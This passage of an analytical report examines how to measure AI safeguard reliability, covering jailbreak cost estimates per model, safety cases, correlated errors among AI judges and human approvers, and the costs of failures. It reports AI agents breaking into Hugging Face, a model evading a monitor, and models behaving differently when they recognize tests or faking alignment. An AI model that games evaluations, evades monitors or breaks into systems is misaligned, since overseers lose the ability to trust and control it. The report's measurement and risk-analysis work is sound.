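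A factor of 10 is a wide margin, but much better than no estimate. The larger problem is that Jones and colleagues assumed that prompts in use would come from the same source as prompts in the test. They did not study attackers who adapt to the model's replies. They tested forecasts only up to about 1,000 times the sample size, and going from thousands of prompts to billions is a far larger step. In most experiments, they measured the probability of one particular harmful answer or keyword, although a model can give the same information in many ways.

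Later work supports the basic idea. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used 30% of a set of 7,725 prompts to forecast the worst risks in the other 70%, and the forecasts were close. The set consisted of 309 queries with 25 paraphrases of each, so it was much less varied than real use.

Another method, importance sampling, deliberately tests the inputs most likely to cause failures, then adjusts the result for how rare those inputs are in ordinary use. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) warns that this can be dangerous because it causes many failures during testing. The warning seems reasonable after the summer's break-ins. The paper instead forecasts an agent's worst failures from a small set of tasks, and trains agents so that these forecasts become more accurate.

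### Measuring what an attack costs

Determined attackers may eventually succeed, so it can be more useful to measure how much time or money they need. For example, FAR.AI's estimates for a universal jailbreak range from $58 to more than $14,000. Even a search that finds no working attack can be used to estimate the minimum effort needed. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, then by the rule of three, at most about 0.3% of such attacks are likely to work, so finding one would take at least about 333 attempts on average.

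Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, can in principle provide similar evidence. If many capable people know about a $20,000 reward and nobody claims it, finding a flaw probably costs them more than that. But an unclaimed reward is weak evidence if few people are looking. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with concrete ways to report jailbreaks. Both companies run bounty programs for jailbreaks that involve weapons of mass destruction. To take part, researchers must be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement, and they cannot see the standard the company will use to grade their reports.

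*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* examines an OpenAI program that began in July 2025 and had rewarded only six reports. The average recent payment was $250, the minimum. According to the post, the most likely explanation is that the systems are robust, but too few searchers or narrow rules could also explain the low numbers.

One of the bounty's rules excludes flaws that can't be reproduced at least half the time. A jailbreak that works once in 10 tries would not qualify, yet someone who tried it 20 times would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker's effort depends on the number of tries, so a bounty that excludes unreliable jailbreaks can make a system look harder to attack than it is.

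### Safety cases

Developers need more than a cost estimate to judge whether a system is safe enough to release. They can write a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, describes how a hypothetical developer might write one for an AI assistant. The developer has red-teamers estimate how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards, then uses the estimate to model how much the assistant would help criminals.

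Here is a simplified version with invented figures. Suppose 200 people a year want an AI system's help with a serious attack, and that help would raise each person's chance of success by two percentage points. Without safeguards, the system would cause an expected 200 × 0.02 = 4 extra successful attacks a year. Red-teamers find that evading the safeguards takes about 100 hours. If only one person in 20 will put in that much work, 10 people get through, and the expected number of extra successful attacks falls to 0.2 a year.

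The weakest figure in this example is the one in 20, because red-teaming cannot measure how persistent criminals are. The calculation also assumes that each person has to find a jailbreak independently. If the first to succeed publishes it, the others may need only minutes. A safety case is useful because critics can find such assumptions and change the numbers.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) notes that evaluating all the safeguards at once is often impractical, so its example includes a way to test them separately and combine the results.

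Anthropic uses the term "risk report" rather than "safety case" for its 60-page assessment of whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage people's work. In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Anthropic's Sam Bowman explains that in other industries "safety case" implies rigorous methods and decades of data on failures, which AI safety doesn't have. The report concluded that the risk of a catastrophe was very low, and a separate team within Anthropic checked the argument.

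### When the model recognizes the test

Unlike a brake valve, an AI model can sometimes tell when it is being tested. If it behaves better when it recognizes a test, its test results will be better than its behavior in use.

Suppose a model passes 3,000 tests without a failure, but recognizes 90% of them as tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 300 are evidence of how it behaves outside testing, so by the rule of three, the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 0.1% to 1%. If the model recognizes every test, the results provide no limit.

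Running more tests of the same kind does not solve this problem. Kaur points out that if a model uses a single strategy whenever it detects a test, all the results depend on that one choice, and thousands of them can reveal nothing beyond it.

A model can also look worse than it is when it recognizes that a test scenario is not real. This may have happened to the newer Claude models in Anthropic's simulations, since they had recognized that the scenarios were simulated.

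Monitoring the system in use avoids some of this uncertainty because the inputs are real. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the riskiest prompts as they arrive and continually updating the forecast. But this evidence comes after release, when a failure can already hurt somebody.

### When evidence goes out of date

A safeguard's clean record applies only to the version of the system that produced it. If a developer retrains the model or changes a filter, the old failure rate may no longer hold.

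When testers find a flaw, fixing it usually makes the system safer. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how bad that fault might be. They see no way to become confident in the fix except to run the changed program for a long time without a failure.

Companies update their models too often to repeat every test in full. *AgentAssay* (2026) proposes a way to retest an AI agent by calculating a range of plausible values for its true pass rate. The agent passes if the whole range is at or above the required level and fails if the whole range is below it. Otherwise, the evidence is insufficient and the verdict is "inconclusive."

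For example, suppose an agent must succeed at least 90% of the time. If it passes 48 out of 50 trials, it scores 96%, but the 95% range runs from about 87% to 99%, so the result is inconclusive. If it passes 192 out of 200, the score is the same, but the range starts at about 92%, so the agent passes.

### Stating a reliability claim

The claim "our safeguards are 99.9% effective" could mean many things. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) calls for explicit claims because no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, add that reliability claims are rarely certain, so people need a formal way to state their confidence in them.

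Amer and colleagues recommend that a policy for an AI safeguard state which errors it tolerates, at what rate, under what use and against which adversary. They also want developers to distinguish proven claims from measured ones and to say who will review mistakes. The table below applies these ideas to an invented chatbot.

| What the claim must state | Example |
|---|---|
| The failure | An answer that a biologist judges would help someone make a listed pathogen |
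| The system | The March version of the model, with both filters switched on |
| Reliability in ordinary use | No failures in 3,000 biology requests drawn at random from April's traffic, so a rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence |
| Resistance to attack | Five experts, working 40 hours each without access to the weights, found no universal jailbreak |
| False alarms | The filters blocked 2% of harmless biology questions |
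| What is proved | The service never sends an answer that the output filter has blocked |
| What is assumed | The biologists noticed every failure, and the model did not behave differently because of the tests |
| When the claim expires | After any change to the model or filters, or when somebody publishes a new kind of attack |
| Who responds | A named safety officer, who can suspend the service |

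The table gives separate results for ordinary use and for attack because no single percentage can cover both. The 3,000 requests are almost no use for judging how well the safeguard would resist a determined attacker, and the 200 hours of expert work do not show how often an ordinary user would receive a dangerous answer by accident.

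## Do several imperfect safeguards add up to a dependable one?

Developers rarely rely on a single safeguard. A chatbot may have an input filter, the model's own training and an output filter, and a harmful answer reaches the user only if all three fail to stop it. Engineers call this *defense in depth*. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) uses the US nuclear regulator's definition, which calls for several independent layers so that "no single layer, no matter how robust, is exclusively relied upon."

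The psychologist James Reason pictured layers of safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* explains that each slice has holes that open and close at random, and that an accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up. Reason distinguished two kinds of hole. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* describes active failures as errors by frontline workers, and latent failures as older weaknesses such as a bad management decision or a flawed design. The misconfigured sandbox in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests was a latent failure, and it did no harm until a model acted on it.

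The picture suits accidents better than attacks, because attackers search for a path through the holes.

### How much a shared cause matters

If three safeguards each miss 10% of harmful outputs and fail independently, 0.1% of harmful outputs get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures come from one cause that defeats all three, such as a language that none of them handles well. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. It occurs 1% of the time, and each layer fails independently another 9% of the time, so the chance that all three fail is about

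0.01 + 0.09³ ≈ 1.1%

That is nearly 11 times the figure for independent layers. A fourth layer with the same weakness would hardly help:

| Share of each layer's failures with a common cause | Three layers all miss | Four layers all miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 5% | 0.59% | 0.51% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

Once layers share even a few of their failures, removing the shared cause is worth more than adding layers.

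Ee and colleagues describe a case that came close to the bottom row. In January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation process. That bomb had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one, and the breakup of the aircraft made two others ineffective. The last one, a simple low-voltage switch, prevented the detonation. Anyone who had multiplied four small failure probabilities together would have badly underestimated the danger, because a single accident disabled three of the mechanisms.

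### Programs that failed together

Engineers once hoped to get independent layers of software by having separate people write the same program. In *N-version programming*, several versions run side by side and the system uses the majority answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently.

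Researchers had 27 students at two universities each write a program for an antimissile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led two or more to fail together on about 127 of the million tests. They actually did so on 1,255, including two tests on which eight programs failed at once.

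Copying is an unlikely explanation, because the common faults that Knight and Leveson analyzed all involved programs from both universities. The students seem to have found the same things hard. For example, three points can lie on a straight line in two ways, depending on which point is in the middle, and more than one student overlooked the same case. Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had studied one small program. They concluded that calculations based on independence can overstate the reliability of N-version programming, not that the technique is useless.

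Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. The agents produced 48 acceptable programs, using various combinations of agent, model and programming language. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake, drawing the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

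Voting still helped, since a single program failed 387 times on average and a majority vote of three failed 131 times. Much of that gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. The other 47 averaged only about 173 failures, so voting did much less to prevent the mistakes that many programs shared.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar pattern across 224 programming problems. Voting among five AI-written programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all the programs, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain.

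### Do alignment techniques share weaknesses?

Nobody has run an experiment like Knight and Leveson's on methods for training advanced AI to behave well. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) instead reasoned about which of seven conditions might make each of seven techniques fail.

Three of the techniques train a model on feedback, one from people, one from another AI, and one from a supervisor weaker than the model. In a fourth, *debate*, two AIs argue in front of a human judge. *Representation engineering* alters the internal patterns that correspond to concepts such as honesty. *Iterated amplification* has a person break hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AIs, then trains a stronger AI on the results. *Scientist AI* is a proposed system that answers questions but pursues no goals.

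| Condition | Techniques that might fail (of 7) |
|---|---|
| The model behaves well in training but generalizes dangerously | 6 |
| AI becomes extremely capable or advances in sudden jumps | 5 |
| Early in training, the model learns to fake good behavior | 5 |
| AI systems collude | 4 |
| Narrow training on something bad, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave broadly | 4 |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | 4 |
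| Developers won't accept the cost of the technique | 2 |

(These counts follow the paper's text, which differs from its summary table on three entries. Dung and Mai leave a few other entries open.)

The three feedback methods are cheap and fit easily into the way companies already build models, but they share five of the seven weaknesses, so combining them adds less protection than it seems to. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, and the main weakness they share is dangerous generalization. However, Dung and Mai know of no highly capable general system trained by debate, and it is an open question whether debate works in practice.

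Dung and Mai call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain." They chose the techniques and conditions as examples, and the table has no probabilities, so a condition that affects six techniques may be less dangerous than one that affects two. They also left out measures that limit the harm from a badly trained model, such as monitoring and sandboxing. A sandbox can fail too, but not because a model generalized badly from its training.

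### When one AI checks another

Many safeguards now use one AI model to judge another's work, which helps little if both make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice answers from hundreds of models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

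In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found that different models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve, and that AI judges give higher marks to models that resemble them. If the trend continues, better models will make fewer mistakes, but a second model will be less likely to notice those that remain.

A larger panel of judges adds surprisingly little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth about

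*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ)

independent votes. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence would predict less than one. Some of the items were ones that people disagree about, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as correct, so the figures may be less bad for questions with clear answers.

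In a test of legal knowledge, AI models failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but all 15 failed on the other 1.6%. Such shared failures matter for safeguards because operators often let any one layer block an output, so a harmful output gets through only when every layer misses it. If the models' errors were independent, all 15 would fail on only about one question in 33,000, even if each model were wrong half the time.

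The obvious remedy is to choose a checker from a different company. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how much this helps when two models each judge whether a claim is true. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

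Under one method of reading the models' judgments, the average correlation was 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. If both models accept 10% of false claims, the formula gives a joint error rate of 4.2% within a family and 3.3% across families. Halving each model's error rate to 5% would lower the within-family rate to 2.0%, so in this example a more accurate checker is a better choice than one from a different family.

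In the actual data, mixing families had a small and inconsistent benefit. The joint error rate fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method of reading the models but rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

Changing the type of AI may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared chatbots with models built specifically to make decisions and found that the two kinds of judge made many of the same errors.

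### The person who clicks "approve"

A human approver ought to be a more independent layer, since people and language models learn in different ways. But this independence helps only if the person is paying attention.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. To test for carelessness, the company had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and showed each of them a clearly dangerous command in a permission prompt at some point in the session. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Of the 1,053, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

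An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic presents the classifier and human review as alternatives, but its data can also be used to estimate their combined effect. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. They would have caught about 16 if their attention had been unrelated to the classifier's errors. Adding human review would therefore have reduced the share of dangerous commands that got through only from 11.0% to 10.4%.

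Anthropic ran this study on its own product and used it to justify showing users fewer prompts. The testers also had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects, so people protecting their own files might do better. Still, the 13.6% success rate would have to rise a lot before human approval became a strong layer.

The decline over a session matches older research on automation. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites work by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, who found that people stop checking a machine that is usually right. Both experts and novices did this, and training did not prevent it. A human supervisor can therefore become less reliable when an agent is usually right.

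People are more critical when the question is worth their time. When Claude presents a whole plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time. Some rejections are presumably about taste rather than safety, but they show that people read the plans.

### Do extra layers cause new accidents?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that an extra safeguard can cause an accident as well as fail to prevent one. In his view, some systems have so many parts interacting in unexpected ways, and trouble spreads through them so fast, that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually. Every safety device adds parts and interactions. At the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit, designers had added metal plates as a late safety measure. In 1966 a piece of one came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

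Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, thought this too pessimistic. They studied organizations that ran dangerous systems with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They attributed the low accident rates to constant training, staff who watch one another's work, and rules that let even junior people stop an operation. Redundancy did seem to work in these *high-reliability organizations*.

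Airlines are good evidence for the Berkeley view. Flying is complicated and fast, and it depends on many layers of protection, yet between February 2009 and January 2025 no crash of a US passenger airliner killed more than one person. But the Berkeley group chose organizations that already had good records, so we can't learn from its work how many others followed the same practices and had accidents anyway.

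The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of US nuclear weapons. He found a long series of near misses, though he had expected the record to support the optimists. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence and set off the sabotage alarm. Because of faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin, the alarm there sounded as the signal to launch nuclear-armed fighters. An officer stopped them before takeoff.

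The alarm, itself a safeguard, created the danger, as Perrow would expect, but the officer, another safeguard, worked. No American nuclear weapon has detonated by accident, so Sagan's cases show that layers can cause trouble, but not that fewer layers would have been safer.

The Berkeley view seems strongest where organizations can learn from many small failures and the technology changes slowly, as in aviation. AI developers replace their models every few months, and their agents can act faster than people can follow, so they are closer to the systems Perrow worried about. The San Francisco blackout caused a small accident of the kind he described, because a step meant to make each car safer was overloaded when hundreds of cars needed it at once. An extra filter on a chatbot is less likely to set off a chain of events, and its usual drawback is more false alarms. If three filters each independently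 block 2% of harmless requests, together they block 5.9%.

### Making layers more independent

Ghanem argues that having different vendors is weak evidence that two models are independent, because vendors train on much of the same public data. A different kind of check, such as a proof checker or a fixed rule against deleting records, is better. It doesn't learn from that data, so there is no reason to expect it to share a language model's blind spots, though it catches only the faults it was designed to catch. Ghanem has not tested this argument on a whole system, but it is consistent with evidence that voting among similar programs brings limited gains.

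Layers also need separate sources of information. The monitor that missed the Claude Mythos 5 break-in relied on the model's own account of its surroundings. A monitor that checked the network traffic would not have needed that account. Similarly, no check against a specification can catch a mistake in the specification, so someone other than its author should review it.

Ghanem recommends having human approvers form a judgment before they see the machine's, and mixing in test cases to keep them alert. The Anthropic figures are a reason to ask approvers less often, and about larger decisions. Operators would then need another way to choose which decisions a person sees, and one option is to pick those on which machines disagree. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red whenever their results differed. The operator of an AI agent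 could likewise pause it and call a person when two automated checkers disagree.

This does nothing about errors that both checkers make, but Gorbett and colleagues found a way to expose some of them without knowing the right answers. They asked each model about a claim and, separately, about its opposite. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. Such contradictions exposed between 5% and 78% of the shared errors, depending on the models and the method. In the rest, the models' answers were consistent, as when both accepted the false claim and rejected the true one.

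Operators can also measure how much the failures of two layers overlap. Ghanem's method compares a checker's miss rate on a particular AI's flaws with its miss rate on flaws planted from elsewhere. Suppose an AI writes a security flaw into 5% of its programs, and a checker misses 10% of planted flaws. If the two were independent, 0.5% of the programs would get through with a flaw. But if the checker misses 30% of the flaws this AI writes, 1.5% get through, three times as many. The result applies only to that pair, so operators have to repeat the measurement whenever either model changes.

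## What do failures cost, and who pays?

When a harmful output or action gets past every safeguard, people who had no say in the system's design often bear much of the loss. The *social cost* of a failure is the combined loss to everyone, including people who never used the system. Some kinds of loss are much easier to quantify than others.

| Kind of cost | Example | Usual way to value it | Main difficulty |
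|---|---|---|---|
| Death and injury | A chatbot encourages a suicide | What people pay to avoid small risks of death | Works only for small risks |
| Money | A criminal clones a relative's voice and asks for a transfer | The sum lost | The criminal might have managed without AI |
| Response and repair | Staff investigate a break-in | Wages, computing, lost business | Companies seldom publish it |
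| Lost privacy | An agent copies user data | Settlements, or surveys of what privacy is worth | Answers vary widely with the question |
| Lost trust | Patients avoid a useful medical tool | Lost sales or a lower share price | Distrust of an unsafe product is a benefit |
| Catastrophe | An attack shuts down a power grid for weeks | Models of the damage | There is little or no data |

Economists value deaths by looking at how people trade money for safety. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a one-in-100,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. That $10 million is called the *value of a statistical life*, and US agencies use figures somewhat above it. It describes choices about small risks, not the price at which anyone would sell their life, so it's useful for deciding whether a safeguard that prevents two deaths a year is worth $15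 million.

Putting a money value on lives is much less useful for the largest risks. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) collects cost estimates for scenarios in which people lose control of AI, and for human extinction it cites a figure of $600 trillion from the American judge Richard Posner. Spread over eight billion people, that is $75,000 each, less than a hundredth of the usual value of a life. Valuing each life at the usual $10 million would give $80,000 trillion, hundreds of times what the world produces in a year. People couldn't pay that much, so the figure can't represent what they would pay. For a scenario with decades of economic disruption, the playbook assumes a loss on the scale of the Great Depression and calls the assumption conservative.

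The costs of responding to a failure are more ordinary, but most of them go unrecorded. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face's staff worked around the clock and reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 logged events, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company also advised users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts. If a million people had spent five minutes each on this, they would have lost more than 80,000 hours that no financial records would show.

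### One disaster against a thousand small losses

Losses from computer failures vary greatly. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) cites insurance claims published in 2019, in which the median cyber incident cost a small or mid-sized business $48,000 and a large organization $1 million. Its example of a failure that affects safety is the 2017 WannaCry attack, which cost Britain's National Health Service an estimated £92 million (about $120 million) and led to 19,000 canceled appointments.

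A US government review recommends using the median for such data because a few huge losses pull up the mean. The median is sensible for describing a typical incident, but expected loss depends on the mean. If 99 incidents cost $48,000 each and one costs $120 million, the median is $48,000 and the mean is about $1.25 million. A company that budgeted for the median would set aside about 4% of its expected loss.

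The same thing happens on a larger scale with catastrophes. A hypothetical AI system causes 1,000 small incidents a year at $48,000 each, for a total of $48 million. It also has an unknown chance of causing a $100 billion disaster.

| Guessed chance of disaster per year | Expected loss from disaster | Compared with the small incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $1 billion | 21 times as large |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 million | Twice as large |
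| 1 in 10,000 | $10 million | About a fifth |
| 1 in 100,000 | $1 million | About a fiftieth |

The disaster and the small incidents carry equal expected harm if the annual chance of a disaster is about one in 2,100. The disaster is the greater concern at a guess of one in 1,000, but the small incidents are at one in 10,000. We can't settle which guess is closer from experience, since by the rule of three it would take about 3,000 years without a disaster to show that the annual chance is below one in 1,000.

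The size of the disaster is also a guess. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report on insurance for AI agents by Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, estimates that a catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it set off an economic slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew coverage. Insurers withdrew terrorism coverage in this way after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the lack of coverage held up construction and grounded aircraft. A total loss of $3 trillion would multiply every figure in the table's second column by 30, and the disaster would then outweigh the small incidents even at a probability of one in 10,000.

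### What failures have cost so far

The best-known measured figure comes from the FBI, which first counted AI-related complaints separately in its report on online crime in 2025. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) lists 22,364 such complaints and $893 million in losses, or about $40,000 per complaint. Those losses were about 4% of the nearly $21 billion lost to all online crime.

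The FBI thinks its figure of $893 million in losses from fraud involving AI may be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Victims often can't tell whether a voice or photograph was fake, and many never complain. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) therefore calls the figure a minimum. The losses that AI added could be smaller, because criminals ran many of the same scams before they had AI. The figure also doesn't show how often safeguards failed, since some of the tools may have had none.

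Incident databases cover more kinds of harm, but they mostly count incidents without estimating their financial cost. In *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues combined three public databases and found 9,001 separate incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. MIT's AI Incident Tracker held 1,498 incidents in June 2026, which *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) breaks down by type. Malicious use was the largest group, with 567 incidents, followed by system failures with 314 and discrimination or toxic content with 243. Only 24 involved socioeconomic or environmental harm.

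That last number probably reflects news coverage more than AI itself. The databases rely heavily on news reports, mostly in English, and the news rarely covers a job applicant whom an algorithm unfairly rejects. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that its sources are biased toward sudden and alarming events. When a child gradually becomes dependent on a chatbot, there may be no single event to report.

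Even a rising count is hard to interpret. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a count mixes three quantities:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms that get recorded

The number of recorded AI incidents can double even as each use becomes safer. This happens if use triples, the rate of incidents per use halves, and the share of incidents that get recorded rises by a third (3 × 0.5 × 1.33 ≈ 2). To separate these three effects, analysts need data on use, which companies seldom publish.

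Counting incidents is also different from counting victims. Mengesha and colleagues searched one database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But the estimated number of harmful conversations rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, because a few of the 2025 entries each described many cases. One of those entries was based on a statement by OpenAI about its own users, so one company's disclosure can change the apparent scale of a problem several thousandfold.

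The cost of the Hugging Face break-in is also uncertain. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million, but this was not an estimate of the damage. eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* explains that the money was for computing power to help Hugging Face's community defend itself, and that OpenAI had not publicly agreed to provide it.

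| Figure | What it covers | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| $893 million | Reported losses from AI-related online crime in 2025 | Measured, from victims' complaints |
| $48,000 | Median cyber incident at a smaller business | Measured, from insurance claims; not specific to AI |
| £92 million | The WannaCry attack on the NHS | Official estimate after the event; not an AI failure |
| $100 million | Hugging Face's request to OpenAI | Asked for, not measured |
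| Several trillion dollars | Lost output after a $100 billion AI catastrophe | Modeled |
| $600 trillion | Human extinction | Modeled |

The measured figures are all far smaller than the modeled ones. This does not show that the danger is exaggerated, because a record of ordinary years would look much the same whether the annual chance of disaster was one in 100 or one in 100,000.

### Why companies buy too little safety

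A company that causes harm usually bears some of the cost. Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026) argues that OpenAI's handling of the break-in will probably affect its share price when it goes public. But other people bear much of the cost. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an *externality*, and the usual example is a factory that pollutes a river.

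Externalities lead companies to spend too little on safety even when their calculations are correct. The following example uses invented figures for a company that bears 20% of the harm its product causes.

| Safeguard | Cost per year | Harm prevented per year | Company's own saving | Does the company buy it? | Should society want it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | $5 million | $50 million | $10 million | Yes | Yes |
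| Live monitoring | $5 million | $20 million | $4 million | No | Yes |
| Third review of every answer | $5 million | $3 million | $0.6 million | No | No |

The company skips live monitoring because it would spend $5 million to save itself $4 million, even though the monitoring would leave society $15 million better off. If the company had to pay for all the harm, it would buy the monitoring. It would still skip the third review, and rightly, because the review costs more than the harm it prevents.

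Allmendinger and colleagues offer some evidence that companies pay more attention to harms that affect the companies themselves. Public companies in the United States must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers compared these disclosures with 1,901 AI incidents for which the company had filed reports both before and after. In half of the incidents, the company never disclosed that type of risk. Companies had disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the press or to elections. In one such case, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%.

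Language models did most of the classification, though they agreed closely with a person on a sample. The result also depends on how finely the researchers divide the risks. With seven broad categories instead of 24 narrow ones, the share of incidents that companies never covered falls from 50% to 42%. A company that leaves a harm out of its filings may also still be working to prevent it. Still, the gap between 67% and 2% is what we would expect if companies mainly track the costs they bear themselves.

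### The weakest model within reach

Misuse creates a further externality because an attacker can choose among models. If all four models in FAR.AI's comparison are good enough for the attacker's purpose, the attacker can choose Grok 4.5, for which finding a universal jailbreak costs $58.

Even if Claude Fable 5 became ten times harder to jailbreak, an attacker could still jailbreak Grok 4.5 for $58. If the price for Grok 4.5 rose to $14,000, the attacker would switch to Gemini 3.1 Pro, at $278. Both of these models have to improve before the lowest available price reaches $14,000, the estimated minimum for the other two. The company with the weakest safeguards therefore undoes some of the value of what other companies spend on theirs, without paying for the loss.

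This applies only when the weaker model is capable enough. If only the best model can help with a certain attack, its safeguards determine the risk until a weaker competitor catches up. An open-weight model that catches up puts a lasting limit on how much safeguards can reduce the risk, because nobody can repair downloaded copies.

The argument also does not apply to harms where no attacker chooses which company's AI to use. A depressed teenager usually talks to whichever chatbot is already on their phone, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face did not choose their developer. In these cases each company's safeguards protect people directly, no matter how bad its competitors' safeguards are.

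### Making developers pay

Lawsuits can move the cost of a failure back to the company that caused it. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that American law does this poorly for AI. A developer is clearly liable only for *negligence*, so the victim must show that the developer skipped an established precaution that would have prevented the injury. If a company does all the standard testing and a criminal then jailbreaks its model to run a huge scam, the company will probably owe nothing. Weil thinks this holds even if the company's engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to work.

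Weil proposes *strict liability*, under which the company pays whether or not it was careful. The law already applies this rule to people who use dynamite or keep tigers. The company in the earlier example would then buy live monitoring even if no other developer did so and no court had heard of it. This matters because the best-known precautions in the field may be inadequate.

Strict liability has less effect when a company can't pay. Lawyers call such a company *judgment-proof*. If a disaster would do harm *h* with probability *p*, and the company has assets *A*, its expected payment is

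*p* × min(*h*, *A*)

A company with $20 billion that risks causing a $100 billion disaster would pay at most a fifth of the loss. It still has a reason to make the disaster less likely, but it gains nothing from a measure that would limit the damage to $30 billion, because it would be bankrupt either way. That measure would save other people $70 billion. Limited assets therefore weaken the incentive to contain a disaster more than the incentive to prevent one.

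*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examined which AI companies could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers cover for any one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay it, most AI startups could not, and it was unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic could. Both have grown a great deal since, so a $20 billion bill is probably less of a threat to them now. But no company could pay for the deaths of a million people, which would come to $10 trillion at $10 million a life.

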